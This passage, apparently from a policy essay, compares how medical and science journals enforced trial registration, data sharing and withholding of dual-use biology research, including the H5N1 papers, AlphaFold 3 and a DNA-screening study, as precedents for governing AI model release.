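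Investigators whom the law doesn't bind provide better evidence of the editors' lasting influence. They account for most of the studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, which suggests that legal duties aren't the only reason people register trials. Malički and colleagues examined 1,091 registered trials linked to seven California universities, all completed between 2014 and 2017. The law required results from only 8 percent of them, but investigators had registered 64 percent by the month the trial started. That share rose from 52 percent of the trials completed in 2014 to about 70 percent of the later ones. Funders and universities had their own requirements, so the journals' rule doesn't explain all of this registration.

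The journal editors probably did more than Congress to make academics register their trials, but the law did more to make companies report the results of failed trials they didn't want to publish. Journals would have as little influence over an AI developer that didn't want to publish a paper as they had over those companies.

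## The same editors' attempt to require data sharing

In January 2016 the ICMJE proposed that its member journals consider a trial for publication only if the investigators agreed to share their patients' data, a much greater burden than registration. The main threat was refusal to publish, as it had been in 2005. The new demand had a good chance of succeeding if registration had spread mainly because leading journals are powerful, but a much smaller one if it had spread mainly because registering a trial takes little effort.

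### The 2016 proposal

A trial paper reports averages and other summaries, which are calculated from a file that records each participant's treatment, measurements and side effects. Other researchers can use the file to check the paper's calculations, test new ideas or combine the trial with similar ones. Before sharing the file, investigators de-identify it by removing names and other details that could reveal who the participants are.

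Taichman, Backus and colleagues (2016) announced the proposal in *Sharing Clinical Trial Data*, published jointly in 14 member journals. Within six months of publication, authors would have to share the de-identified data needed to reproduce the paper's results. The editors considered sharing an ethical obligation because participants had put themselves at risk. The requirement would apply only to trials that began enrolling at least a year after the committee adopted it, to give investigators time to plan for sharing in their consent forms and ethics applications.

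Authors could have managed access to the data, instead of putting it on the open web, by making applicants get approval from an independent reviewer and sign an agreement. But they would have had to declare these terms in the trial's registry entry and could not have tightened them later. Outsiders could then have compared what investigators promised with what they delivered, as the COMPare team was doing with outcomes.

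The timing weakened the proposal. Investigators have to register a trial before an editor will consider their paper, but they could have waited to share the data until six months after publication, when they already had the publication they wanted. An editor who learned of a broken promise could ask for an explanation, publish an expression of concern, inform the funder or, in some cases, retract the paper. Journals can be very slow to take such steps, as the history of Study 329 shows.

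### Objections from trialists

The editors received 319 comments, according to TCTMD's *ICMJE Gets an Earful on Its Data-Sharing Proposal for Clinical Trials* (2016). Some of the strongest opposition came from academics who run large trials. A research institute at McMaster University in Canada wrote that "forced data sharing" would bring no net benefit to patients, investigators, sponsors or society, TCTMD reported.

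Five McMaster researchers developed the case in *Toward Fairness in Data Sharing* (Devereaux, Guyatt and colleagues, 2016), which 282 investigators in 33 countries endorsed. The paper is mainly about credit. A large trial can take a decade, and investigators put in the work partly for the chance to lead later papers based on the same data. If they had to share the data six months after the first paper, they would be competing for those later papers with people who had done none of the work. Fewer doctors might then agree to recruit patients, and some investigators might hold back their main results until they had several papers ready, which would worsen the delays in publishing trials.

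Devereaux and colleagues wanted investigators to have exclusive use of the data for two years after the first paper, plus six months for every year the trial had taken, up to five years in total. That would be two and a half years for a one-year trial and five years for a trial of six years or more.

They also objected to the expense. Journals had published more than 27,000 randomised trials in 2010, and preparing so many files for outsiders would probably take money and staff away from new trials. They thought people who wanted the data should pay towards the cost of the trial as well as of preparing the file. If the aim was to make readers trust a result, they argued, journals should have an independent statistician confirm it before publication. This is a good way to check results, but it would not help researchers who want to combine data from many trials.

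ACCESS CV, a group of academic heart research organisations, supported sharing in principle but warned that outsiders could misuse the data. Its *Sharing Data from Cardiovascular Clinical Trials* (2016) pointed out that a trial database can hold millions of data points, so people who don't know how it is organised may report errors that aren't there. Outsiders who run many unplanned analyses will also find some false effects by chance, just as investigators do when they test 20 outcomes. The group also listed patient privacy as a risk, because even with names removed, someone might recognise a patient with a rare disease from an age and a date of treatment.

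Companies had complained the most about registration, but the industry was not united against this proposal. EFSPI (2016), a European federation of drug industry statisticians, agreed with the general approach as long as researchers kept patient data strictly confidential. GlaxoSmithKline and Johnson & Johnson had already begun sharing trial data through repositories that check applicants.

### Replies from supporters

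Supporters had wanted data sharing for years. In *Sharing raw data from clinical trials* (2016), Vickers recalled arguing a decade earlier that trialists routinely refused to share data and had no rational basis for refusing. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that data sharing held "incredible promise" for medical research, according to the Health Research Alliance's *Statement of Data Sharing Goals for Nonprofit Funders of Clinical Trials* (2018).

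The best evidence for data sharing is that reanalysis sometimes changes how a trial is interpreted. *The data transparency crisis in research* (Martin-Rodriguez, Fernandez-Gonzalo and Moher, 2026) describes a review of 37 published reanalyses of trial data, 13 of which reached a different interpretation from the original paper. The true rate of disagreement is probably lower, because a reanalysis that confirms the original is less interesting to publish. ACCESS CV had also warned of this bias.

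The editors' proposal offered the original investigators some protection over credit, since it would have required people who reused data to cite the dataset, explain how their analysis differed from earlier ones and try to collaborate with those investigators. But the editors admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to give enough credit when collaboration wasn't possible. After the two groups of trialists published their objections, Darren Taichman, the proposal's lead author, said the committee had already heard these points in the comments and was studying them, according to *Researchers oppose data-sharing proposal* (Murray, 2016).

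The two sides were closer than the phrase "forced data sharing" suggests. Devereaux's group accepted that there might be a case for sharing data from large trials after a suitable delay. The editors could have met much of the objection about credit by allowing two to five years before sharing instead of six months. But a longer delay would not have provided money to prepare the data or a place to store it.

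### A requirement to say yes or no

In June 2017 the editors dropped the requirement to share data. Taichman, Sahni and colleagues (2017), in *Data Sharing Statements for Clinical Trials*, wrote that "the requisite mechanisms are not in place to mandate universal data sharing". They also cited the resources sharing would take, the real or perceived risks to participants, and the need to protect researchers' interests.

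They adopted two milder conditions of publication. Since 1 July 2018, papers on clinical trials "must contain a data sharing statement", according to the ICMJE's recommendations. In it, authors must say whether they will share individual participants' data and, if so, which data, when, with whom, for what purposes and how. Investigators whose trials began enrolling on or after 1 January 2019 must also put a data sharing plan in the registry entry.

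The committee accepts "No" as an answer, but not "undecided". The 2017 editorial included a sample statement that answers "No" to the first question and "Not available" or "Not applicable" to the rest. The editors wrote that the requirements "do not yet mandate data sharing", although an editor could consider an author's answer when deciding on a paper. The new rule required a few sentences, so following it took about as little effort as following the registration rule.

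### Promises and data

*Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trial papers published in the leading journals JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine between July 2018 and April 2020. In 334 of them (69 percent), the authors said they would share data. The figure was 89 percent for trials funded only by the NIH and 61 percent for trials funded only by companies. Of the 153 papers whose authors declined, 83 included no reason.

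But only two of the 334 datasets, both from the same trial, were free for anyone to download from a journal's website. Most authors had promised access on request or after a delay, so that figure makes them look worse than they were. Danchev and colleagues did not test the promises to share on request. They did check the 89 papers whose authors had promised to use a repository, and found data for 17. For about half of the other 72, the authors had said they would wait for an embargo to end or a regulator to approve the product, so some of those datasets may have appeared later.

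Other researchers have tested data-sharing promises by emailing authors. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* did this for a sample of research articles published before the ICMJE's policy, when The BMJ already asked authors about data sharing. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) contacted a much larger group, according to Martin-Rodriguez and colleagues. In *Data sharing in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*, Goldstein, Armond and colleagues (2026) asked for data from 217 trials in which groups of patients, such as those at different hospitals, switched to a new treatment at different times.

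| What authors had promised | Source | Promises tested | Data obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data from BMJ articles, 2009–2015 | *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* | 38 | 6 (16%) |
| Trial data in a repository, 2018–2020 | Danchev and colleagues | 89 | 17 (19%) |
| Willingness to share data from published articles | Gabelica and colleagues, cited by Martin-Rodriguez and colleagues | 1,792 | 123 (7%) |
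| Data on request from stepped-wedge trials, 2016–2023 | Goldstein and colleagues | 89 | about 30 (34%) |

The samples differ too much for the table to show a trend. Goldstein's study is the most informative about the statements themselves because it also included trials without a clear one. The team obtained data from 34 percent of the trials whose authors had offered it on request and from the same share of those with no clear statement, so in these trials the offer did not predict whether readers would get the data.

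*Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared trials published in ten leading surgical journals before and after the ICMJE's policy, and found usable data for two of 65 trials in each period. Only one of the ten journals had a policy that matched the ICMJE's, so the result partly reflects a failure to adopt the rule. Still, the researchers could not get data for any of the trials whose authors had said they intended to share it.

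The registered plans at least let outsiders catch inconsistencies. *Practice of data sharing plans in clinical trial registrations* compared registry entries with papers in six leading journals and found that the data sharing plans disagreed in 216 of 376 trials. The ICMJE lets investigators change a plan if they update the registry and the paper, but many evidently had not kept the two consistent.

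### The BMJ makes sharing compulsory

The BMJ, a founding member of the ICMJE, later went much further than the committee. Since 2013 it had required researchers to share data from drug and device trials on reasonable request, and in 2015 it extended this to all trials. Loder, Macdonald and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Mandatory data and code sharing for research published by The BMJ*, "Sadly, not all authors honoured this promise". For trials submitted from 1 May 2024, the journal has required authors to put the data in a lasting, publicly accessible repository before publication. Its editors can therefore refuse to publish until the data are there, which the 2016 proposal would not have let them do.

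*Availability of individual patient data* compared BMJ trials published in 2023, before the change, with trials submitted and published under the new rule by the end of 2025. None of the 32 earlier trials had openly available data, compared with 19 of the 33 later ones (58 percent). At five other major journals with weaker rules, the rate in 2025 was between 0 and 5.6 percent. The BMJ's enforcement was incomplete, since seven papers gave repository links that led to no data.

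The numbers are small, but a jump from 0 to 58 percent is hard to attribute to chance, or to a general change in attitudes, since the other five journals barely changed. Some investigators who didn't want to share may have sent their trials elsewhere, which would make the rule look better at persuading people to share than it was. The BMJ did not obviously run short of trials, though, since the two samples are almost the same size.

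*How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available* found a similar pattern. In journals that required a data statement, 45 of 51 articles included one, but in journals that required data sharing, authors made data available for 14 of 29 articles. The odds of sharing were still nearly ten times as high in journals that required it as in journals with no policy. Encouraging authors to share without requiring it made no detectable difference.

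### Why registration was easier to require

An investigator can register a trial in minutes, but sharing its data means de-identifying and documenting a large file, arranging consent and perhaps answering applicants for years. Investigators who share data also give up a head start on later papers, and extra funding would not make up for that. Researchers could object to a rule on withholding AI models for a similar reason, because they might lose users and citations even though complying would take little work.

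Data repositories were also less ready than trial registries had been. In 2005 investigators could all use ClinicalTrials.gov, but in 2016 they had to choose among separate repositories with their own rules, and the one run by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute held only 100 studies that May. Five months after the editors announced their plan, Bierer, Li and colleagues (2016) were still proposing a common platform in *A Global, Neutral Platform for Sharing Trial Data*. The platform opened as Vivli in 2018, and The BMJ recommended it when the journal made data sharing compulsory.

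The objectors were also harder to dismiss. The main resistance in 2005 had come from drug companies after the paroxetine scandal, but in 2016 it came from leading academics whose trials the member journals wanted to publish and who could plausibly say the rule would harm medical research. The editors had no comparable scandal to cite, and instead cited participants' sacrifices and a growing consensus among funders.

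Finally, an editor can check registration by comparing two dates, but a link to a dataset may be empty, as some of The BMJ's were. Even when the data are there, someone has to rerun the analysis to know whether they are complete. The researchers who studied surgical journals reanalysed the few trials for which they had data, but in two cases they needed clarification from the authors, and one team never replied.

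Journals' current policies reflect the difference between the two requests. In *Medical Journal Policies on Requirements for Clinical Trial Registration, Reporting Guidelines, and Data Sharing*, Hwang, Song and colleagues surveyed 380 journals that had each published at least 20 trials in 2023. They found that 84 percent required registration, 56 percent required a description of the data sharing plan and only 27 percent required authors to make participants' data public. These figures overstate the requirements, because the survey counted "should" as a requirement.

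Registration was less burdensome than data sharing, better served by repositories, less opposed and easier to check, so a single comparison can't show which difference mattered most. It does show that control over publication was not enough to make the ICMJE adopt a burdensome rule. It can't show whether authors would have defied such a rule, because the committee never imposed one, though The BMJ's experience suggests that many would have complied. The light burden of registration may therefore have mattered as much to the editors, who had to agree on the rule and defend it, as to the authors who had to obey it.

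## Editors' agreement to hold back dangerous biology, 2003 to 2012

With both the registration rule and the data sharing proposal, editors asked researchers to make more information public. In February 2003, a year and a half before the registration rule, another group of editors had agreed to hold back biology papers that could help someone build a weapon. Their agreement is the closest precedent for journals acting together to withhold dangerous work. It has kept very little out of print, and people disagree about whether that is because few papers needed to be withheld.

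### After the anthrax letters

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and news organisations in the United States. Biologists were already worried about what they published. Earlier that year, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), researchers in Australia had reported a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. They had been trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents, but some readers feared that the technique would also work on smallpox. Research that has legitimate aims but could help others cause harm is called dual-use research.

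Defrancesco's *Bioterrorism papers under scrutiny* reports that by the summer of 2002, some authors were asking to leave crucial details out of their papers. Ronald Atlas, president of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes many of the field's journals, asked the National Academy of Sciences to bring publishers together. Scientists, editors and security experts met in Washington on 9 January 2003. The next day a smaller group worked on a joint statement, which it released on 15 February.

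The 32 signatories included the editors of Nature, Science and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Senior editors from the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA, which helped announce the registration rule the following year, also signed. Others were scientists or US officials. Park reports in *New standards for publication of sensitive research* that Atlas wanted every journal to join because "it can't be done by one country alone".

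Hagmann's *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* reports that some people saw the statement as an attempt to prevent heavy-handed government regulation. That is plausible, since the US government was considering new requirements at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013).

### What the editors promised

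The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) has four clauses. First, the signatories affirmed that journals must publish work in enough detail for other scientists to reproduce it. Second, they promised to deal responsibly with any security problems in submitted papers, and to get better at spotting them. Third, they said journals should consider how to review such papers. Some already had procedures, and others undertook to set them up and tell their readers and authors. Fourth, they recognised that an editor might sometimes conclude that the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighed the potential benefit to society, in which case "the paper should be modified, or not be published".

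An outsider could check whether a journal had announced a review procedure, but not whether its editors were applying the last clause properly. The signatories believed some information was too dangerous to publish, but admitted they could not specify it "with lists or definitions". They also left editors to resolve a conflict between the first clause and the last, because a paper detailed enough for other scientists to repeat the work may also be detailed enough for a terrorist to use.

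| | Registration rule (2004) | Editors' statement (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | Trials that assign people to a treatment or comparison group | Any paper an editor considers too dangerous |
| What authors must do beforehand | Enter the trial in a public registry | Nothing |
| Deadline | Enrolment of the first patient | None |
| What the editor checks | The date of the registry entry | The likely harms and benefits of publication |
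| What the editor does about a problem | Refuses the paper | Asks for changes or refuses the paper |
| What outsiders can check | The registry entry against the paper | Nothing, unless the journal discloses its decision |

An editor applying the 2003 statement has to predict what unknown people might do with a paper, then weigh that against benefits that may be years away, rather than compare two dates. Two careful editors could reach opposite decisions about the same paper without either breaking the agreement.

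Scientists also can't prove to an editor that they haven't shared a dangerous method, whereas trial investigators can prove compliance by pointing to a registry entry. Even if a manuscript omits a detail, its author may already have described it at a conference or posted it online. The signatories acknowledged that scientists communicate in these ways too, and said journals could encourage them to do so safely.

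Later in 2003, a National Academies committee chaired by Gerald Fink, who had signed the editors' statement, did produce a list. It named seven kinds of experiment that deserved a security review, including work that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible, according to *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014). An editor can use a list like this to decide which papers to examine, but not which ones to refuse. On the committee's advice, the US government also created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that could review individual papers.

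Two papers in 2005 showed how little outside advice constrained the journals. Science asked researchers who had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus to consult government experts. The NSABB then approved their paper but suggested changes to the text, and Science published it without them. PNAS delayed a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply after a senior US health official objected. After meeting with the government, the journal published the paper as originally accepted, along with a commentary.

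### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it often kills those it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal. In 2011 two teams with US government funding found that altered versions of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to Nature.

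The US government asked the NSABB to review both papers. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but remove the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. On 20 December 2011 the NIH announced that the health department had passed this nonbinding recommendation to the authors and editors. The board's members called it "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences" in an explanation reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

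Both journals voluntarily held the papers back. The US government began working on a way to give the missing details to researchers and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers began a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which was eventually extended to a year.

The WHO then gathered 22 experts in Geneva in February. They decided that delaying both papers and publishing them in full would be better for public health than quickly publishing parts of them, according to UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012). The group had some stake in the decision, because it included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the US institute that had funded them, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

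The authors revised their papers, and the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, when its members questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The board added that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

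### The arguments over publication

The board originally argued for removing details because a person, group or government could use them to start a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. Publishing only the basic finding would still warn the world that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. In March the six dissenters thought that Fouchier's revised paper still contained information that someone could misuse in the near term. They also doubted that it would help health officials much, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Two board members, Michael Osterholm and David Relman, argued for caution because a catastrophe was possible and the benefits were unclear.

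The majority had decided that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because neither seemed to describe a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Kawaoka's virus had not killed the ferrets, and existing vaccines worked against it. The majority also thought the findings could help scientists watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose strains for vaccines. Finally, it feared other countries would cooperate less if the United States appeared to be keeping useful health information to itself. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries that provide flu samples are supposed to share in the benefits of research on them, and some might have stopped sending samples.

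Removing the details also posed a practical problem, because nobody had found a workable way to get them to the people who needed them, such as officials monitoring outbreaks in Asia. Kenneth Berns, a member of the board, said that its members "found out they couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency would take on the job, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that no single authority could decide who should receive the information, because one of the teams was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international. US policy since 1985 had also allowed only open publication or classification as a government secret, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. Classification was impractical because the researchers had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

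The new evidence the board had seen by its second vote may have justified its reversal, but Berns's account suggests that members also changed their minds because they had no workable alternative to full publication. One member complained to the NIH, in a letter that was later leaked, that the process had been biased towards finding a way "to get us out of this difficult situation". Managed access to an AI model would similarly require someone with the authority and the money to decide who gets it.

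Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and Science published Fouchier's in June. Nature had commissioned its own assessment of the risks, which favoured full publication, and its editors stressed that outside advice did not bind them. They said that in future they would not consider removing key details from a paper or limiting them to selected readers. In 2003 Nature's editor had agreed that dangerous papers "should be modified, or not be published". The journal had now largely ruled out modification, so its editors would have to either publish a dangerous paper in full or refuse it.

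Michael Imperiale, another board member, said in 2025 that the journals, the authors and the NIH had not heeded the board's first recommendation, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). His criticism is a little harsh, since the journals waited months and published only after the board reversed itself, though they could legally have published at any time.

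### A rare danger or a vague test?

*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) reports that ASM's journals have never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns. Imperiale said in 2025 that the society had still never rejected a paper for this reason, although it had asked some authors for changes. Rappert reports that the Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of its 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them over dual-use concerns.

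There have been a few refusals elsewhere. *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (Nightingale, 2015) describes an editor who told a 2008 meeting that her journal had turned down two papers on security grounds. One author had refused to make changes that satisfied her, and another publication later printed that paper. Most of the trials that The BMJ refused also appeared elsewhere, but the whole aim of the security refusals was to keep the papers' contents secret, and publication elsewhere defeats that aim.

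One explanation for the low numbers is that very few papers are dangerous. ASM does seem to look for them, since it searches manuscripts for worrying terms and asks reviewers about possible misuse. A flagged paper goes to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. A 2012 government review also found few cases. Of 785 NIH projects on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, the NIH designated only ten as "dual-use research of concern", the official term for work that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Seven of the ten involved influenza. If only about 1 percent of projects in the riskiest field qualify, few papers in biology as a whole should qualify.

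Rappert favours the other explanation, that the test was too vague to catch much. Reviewers tended to assume that research would bring benefits but expected somebody to demonstrate the harm. To demonstrate harm, a reviewer would have to estimate the chance that unknown people would someday use a particular paper to build an unspecified weapon. Nobody had an agreed method for this, so the harm would hardly ever seem to outweigh the benefit. Rappert also cites a 2007 survey in which nearly one in six life scientists said they had changed their own research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16 percent of those contacted completed the survey, so the true share may be much lower. The finding also fits either explanation, since scientists who choose to drop or alter risky work leave less for editors to find.

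The vote on Fouchier's paper is better evidence that the test is hard to apply. Eighteen experts who had read the same manuscript, questioned its author and heard a secret briefing could not agree on whether it contained information that someone could soon misuse, and a journal editor would usually know far less than they did. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience told the 2025 National Academies workshop that reviewers of a more recent paper had disagreed in a similar way, and he called for "more formal norms" on what counts as a significant hazard.

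Both explanations are probably partly right. Dangerous papers seem to be rare, but the low number of refusals is not evidence that editors handled them well, because the number would be just as low if editors had missed several. The National Academies noted in 2017 that there were still no agreed guidelines on when to modify or refuse a paper, and that nobody collected figures across journals on how often editors did so. Without a public record like the one the COMPare team used, outsiders could not check how editors applied the 2003 agreement.

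The agreement did not spread far either. *One Study, Two Paths* cites a survey in which only 7.7 percent of journals had a written policy on dual-use research. Nightingale thought the ICMJE and similar bodies had an "unappreciated powerful role" in aligning journals' policies. These bodies might get more journals to adopt a policy, but editors would still have to judge each paper without a clear test.

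One of the few clear examples of successful withholding came in 2013, when researchers in California reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. The researchers themselves worried about releasing its genetic sequence, and the Journal of Infectious Diseases waived its usual requirement that authors make sequences public. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, knew of no earlier redaction in the life sciences for security reasons. Scientists later found that available antitoxins did work against the toxin, so the precaution may have been unnecessary. But the researchers had said exactly what they were withholding, and planned to withhold it only until there was an antitoxin. Anyone could check whether they had kept to this by searching public databases for the sequence.

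## Two AI biology papers published with material held back

Nature and Science have each published a paper on AI and biology and allowed its authors to withhold some material. Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the model's code, an omission that mainly benefited the developers' drug business. Science published a study of DNA screening in October 2025 and let an outside body hold the data and software that someone might misuse. The authors wanted to withhold material in both cases, so neither shows that a journal can make unwilling authors do so.

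### AlphaFold 3 without its code

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a related company that develops drugs, built AlphaFold 3 to predict the three-dimensional structures of biological molecules. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules, and predicts how all these molecules fit together. This is useful in drug research because many drugs work by attaching to a protein.

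A user enters the sequences or chemical formulas of the molecules. The model starts with their atoms in random positions and adjusts them in steps until they form a likely structure. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the model on 428 known structures of small molecules attached to proteins. The model was far more accurate than the standard software, even though that software had been given part of the answer.

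The paper came out on 8 May 2024 without the code or the weights. The developers provided pseudocode, an outline that a programmer would have to turn into working software. They also opened a free website where people could run ten predictions a day for non-commercial purposes. The site accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so nobody outside the companies could try the model on a new drug candidate, even though the ability to make such predictions was one of the paper's central claims.

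The peer reviewers could not run the code either. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, who reviewed the paper, asked for it repeatedly. He told the editors that publishing without it "would be a mistake", and they did not show him the revised paper before publication, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

### Nature's exception and the protest

Nature's policy is that authors should make code available on reasonable request. Its editors consider any reason for not sharing, but "reserve the right to decline the paper if important code is unavailable".

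In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein folding paper* (2024), Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the editors weigh many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", and work with authors on alternatives to releasing code, such as pseudocode. A Nature editorial on 22 May gave a different reason for publishing without code. It said that most of the world's research is privately funded and never appears in a peer-reviewed journal, and that Nature wanted companies to submit more of it.

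Ten scientists, including Dunbrack, had sent Nature a protest letter on 14 May, and more than 1,050 others had endorsed it by the end of the month. In the letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues (2024) argued that scientists could not check the paper's claims or build on the model as they had with AlphaFold 2, whose code was open. They expected it would take months to turn the pseudocode into a program of similar quality. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought an announcement that disclosed so little belonged on a company website. They wanted Nature to enforce its policies on giving code to reviewers and readers "regardless of who the authors are".

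Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that Nature seemed to expect code from academics but not from companies. The editors' best defence is that DeepMind could have kept the whole method secret, and a paper with detailed pseudocode is more useful to other scientists than no paper. AlQuraishi's own group had already begun using the pseudocode to rebuild the model. But this defence does not explain why a reviewer could not see the code in confidence.

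The developers changed course before the journal did. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, they announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. An essay in Undark objected that a post on X did not bind DeepMind to anything, but DeepMind kept its promise. It released the code and weights on 11 November, according to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024). On 27 November, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Addendum*, updated the Nature paper with a link to the code.

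Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* reports that anyone can now download AlphaFold 3's code, under a licence that forbids commercial use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* states that researchers have to apply for the weights through a form. They may use the weights only for non-commercial purposes and only if they got them directly from Google. Google decides on each request "at Google's sole discretion" and aims to reply within three business days.

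### Commercial secrecy or safety?

Skipper mentioned biosecurity when describing how Nature makes such decisions in general, but did not say it was the reason for this one. The developers gave a commercial reason. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, said they had to balance access for scientists against "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024).

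DeepMind's own safety assessment, published the same day as the paper, also makes biosecurity an unlikely motive. The company had consulted more than 50 experts while developing the AlphaFold models. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, concluded that the model "can be safely released" and did not materially increase risk compared with similar tools already available. They noted that it predicts the structures of molecules but does not design new ones. The assessment accompanied a release through a website, so it does not quite establish that giving out the weights would be safe, but the company offered the weights to academics six months later.

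The restrictions also fit a commercial motive better. Barring commercial users and new drug-like molecules protects a drug developer from competitors, but a ban on commercial use would do little to deter a terrorist. For biosecurity, DeepMind planned a separate and much narrower measure, a trial of screening users' requests on the website, which it described as preparation for more powerful models in future.

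Four months earlier, *Protein design meets biosecurity* (Baker and Church, 2024), an editorial in Science, had urged publishers, funders and policymakers to discourage "the use of biosecurity as an excuse to not share new methods". Nature did not tell readers how much weight it had given to safety in its decision on AlphaFold 3, so they could not judge whether the exception was justified. A journal that wanted authors to withhold dangerous models would need to state its reasons more clearly, or scientists would suspect it of protecting companies.

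### A third party holds the data

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers are asking for something dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*, found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins in ways that this software missed. The team withheld material from the paper because they feared misuse. They also told the companies in confidence and did not publish until improved software was in wide use.

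The first fixes took a week or two. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft recalled on a company podcast that deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years. Some experts told the team that nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought the details should never be shared because the possible harm was too great. At the 2025 National Academies workshop, James Diggans, a co-author of the study, said the most cautious reviewers could have an outsized influence, because information kept being removed until everyone was satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreement by experiment, since that would have meant making the proteins to see whether they worked as weapons.

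In December 2024, the team posted an early version of the paper with much of the detail removed. When the team submitted the paper to Science, the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive material. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues then proposed that an outside organisation hold this material and decide who could have it. They worked out the terms with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and Science accepted them.

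IBBIS took on the job that no agency had wanted for the bird flu papers. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that, to the team's knowledge, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

### How IBBIS judges requests

The researchers first decided what to withhold by asking, for each kind of material, whether publishing it would help someone who wanted to do harm do more than they already could with freely available tools. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said in the podcast that this comparison allowed them to publish more, and that the final paper restored much of what the early version had left out. The researchers sorted the remaining data and software into three tiers by how much each might help someone do harm.

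A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian said the rules were about "what gets you out" rather than what gets you in, meaning that IBBIS expects to approve most applicants unless it finds a reason to refuse. Someone without a recognised institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS gives its reasons to anyone it turns down, and they can reply. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

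Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and running the scheme permanently. The company's announcement does not give the amount. The terms sensibly allow the material to be declassified if the risk falls, and provide for another organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

However, IBBIS is not fully independent of the study. Alexanian is one of the paper's authors, and Microsoft, which led the research, pays for the scheme. A scientist who suspects a mistake in the paper may therefore have to ask an author's employer for the data needed to prove it. Giving refused applicants reasons protects them somewhat, but letting them appeal to someone outside IBBIS would be better.

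It is also too early to say how well the scheme works. Microsoft's accounts of it date from the month of publication, when Alexanian still called it a pilot and hoped a number of people would apply. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how many researchers have asked for access, how many IBBIS has refused and how long decisions take. Publishing these figures regularly would not reveal anything dangerous.

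### Could another journal do the same?

| | AlphaFold 3 in Nature | DNA screening study in Science |
|---|---|---|
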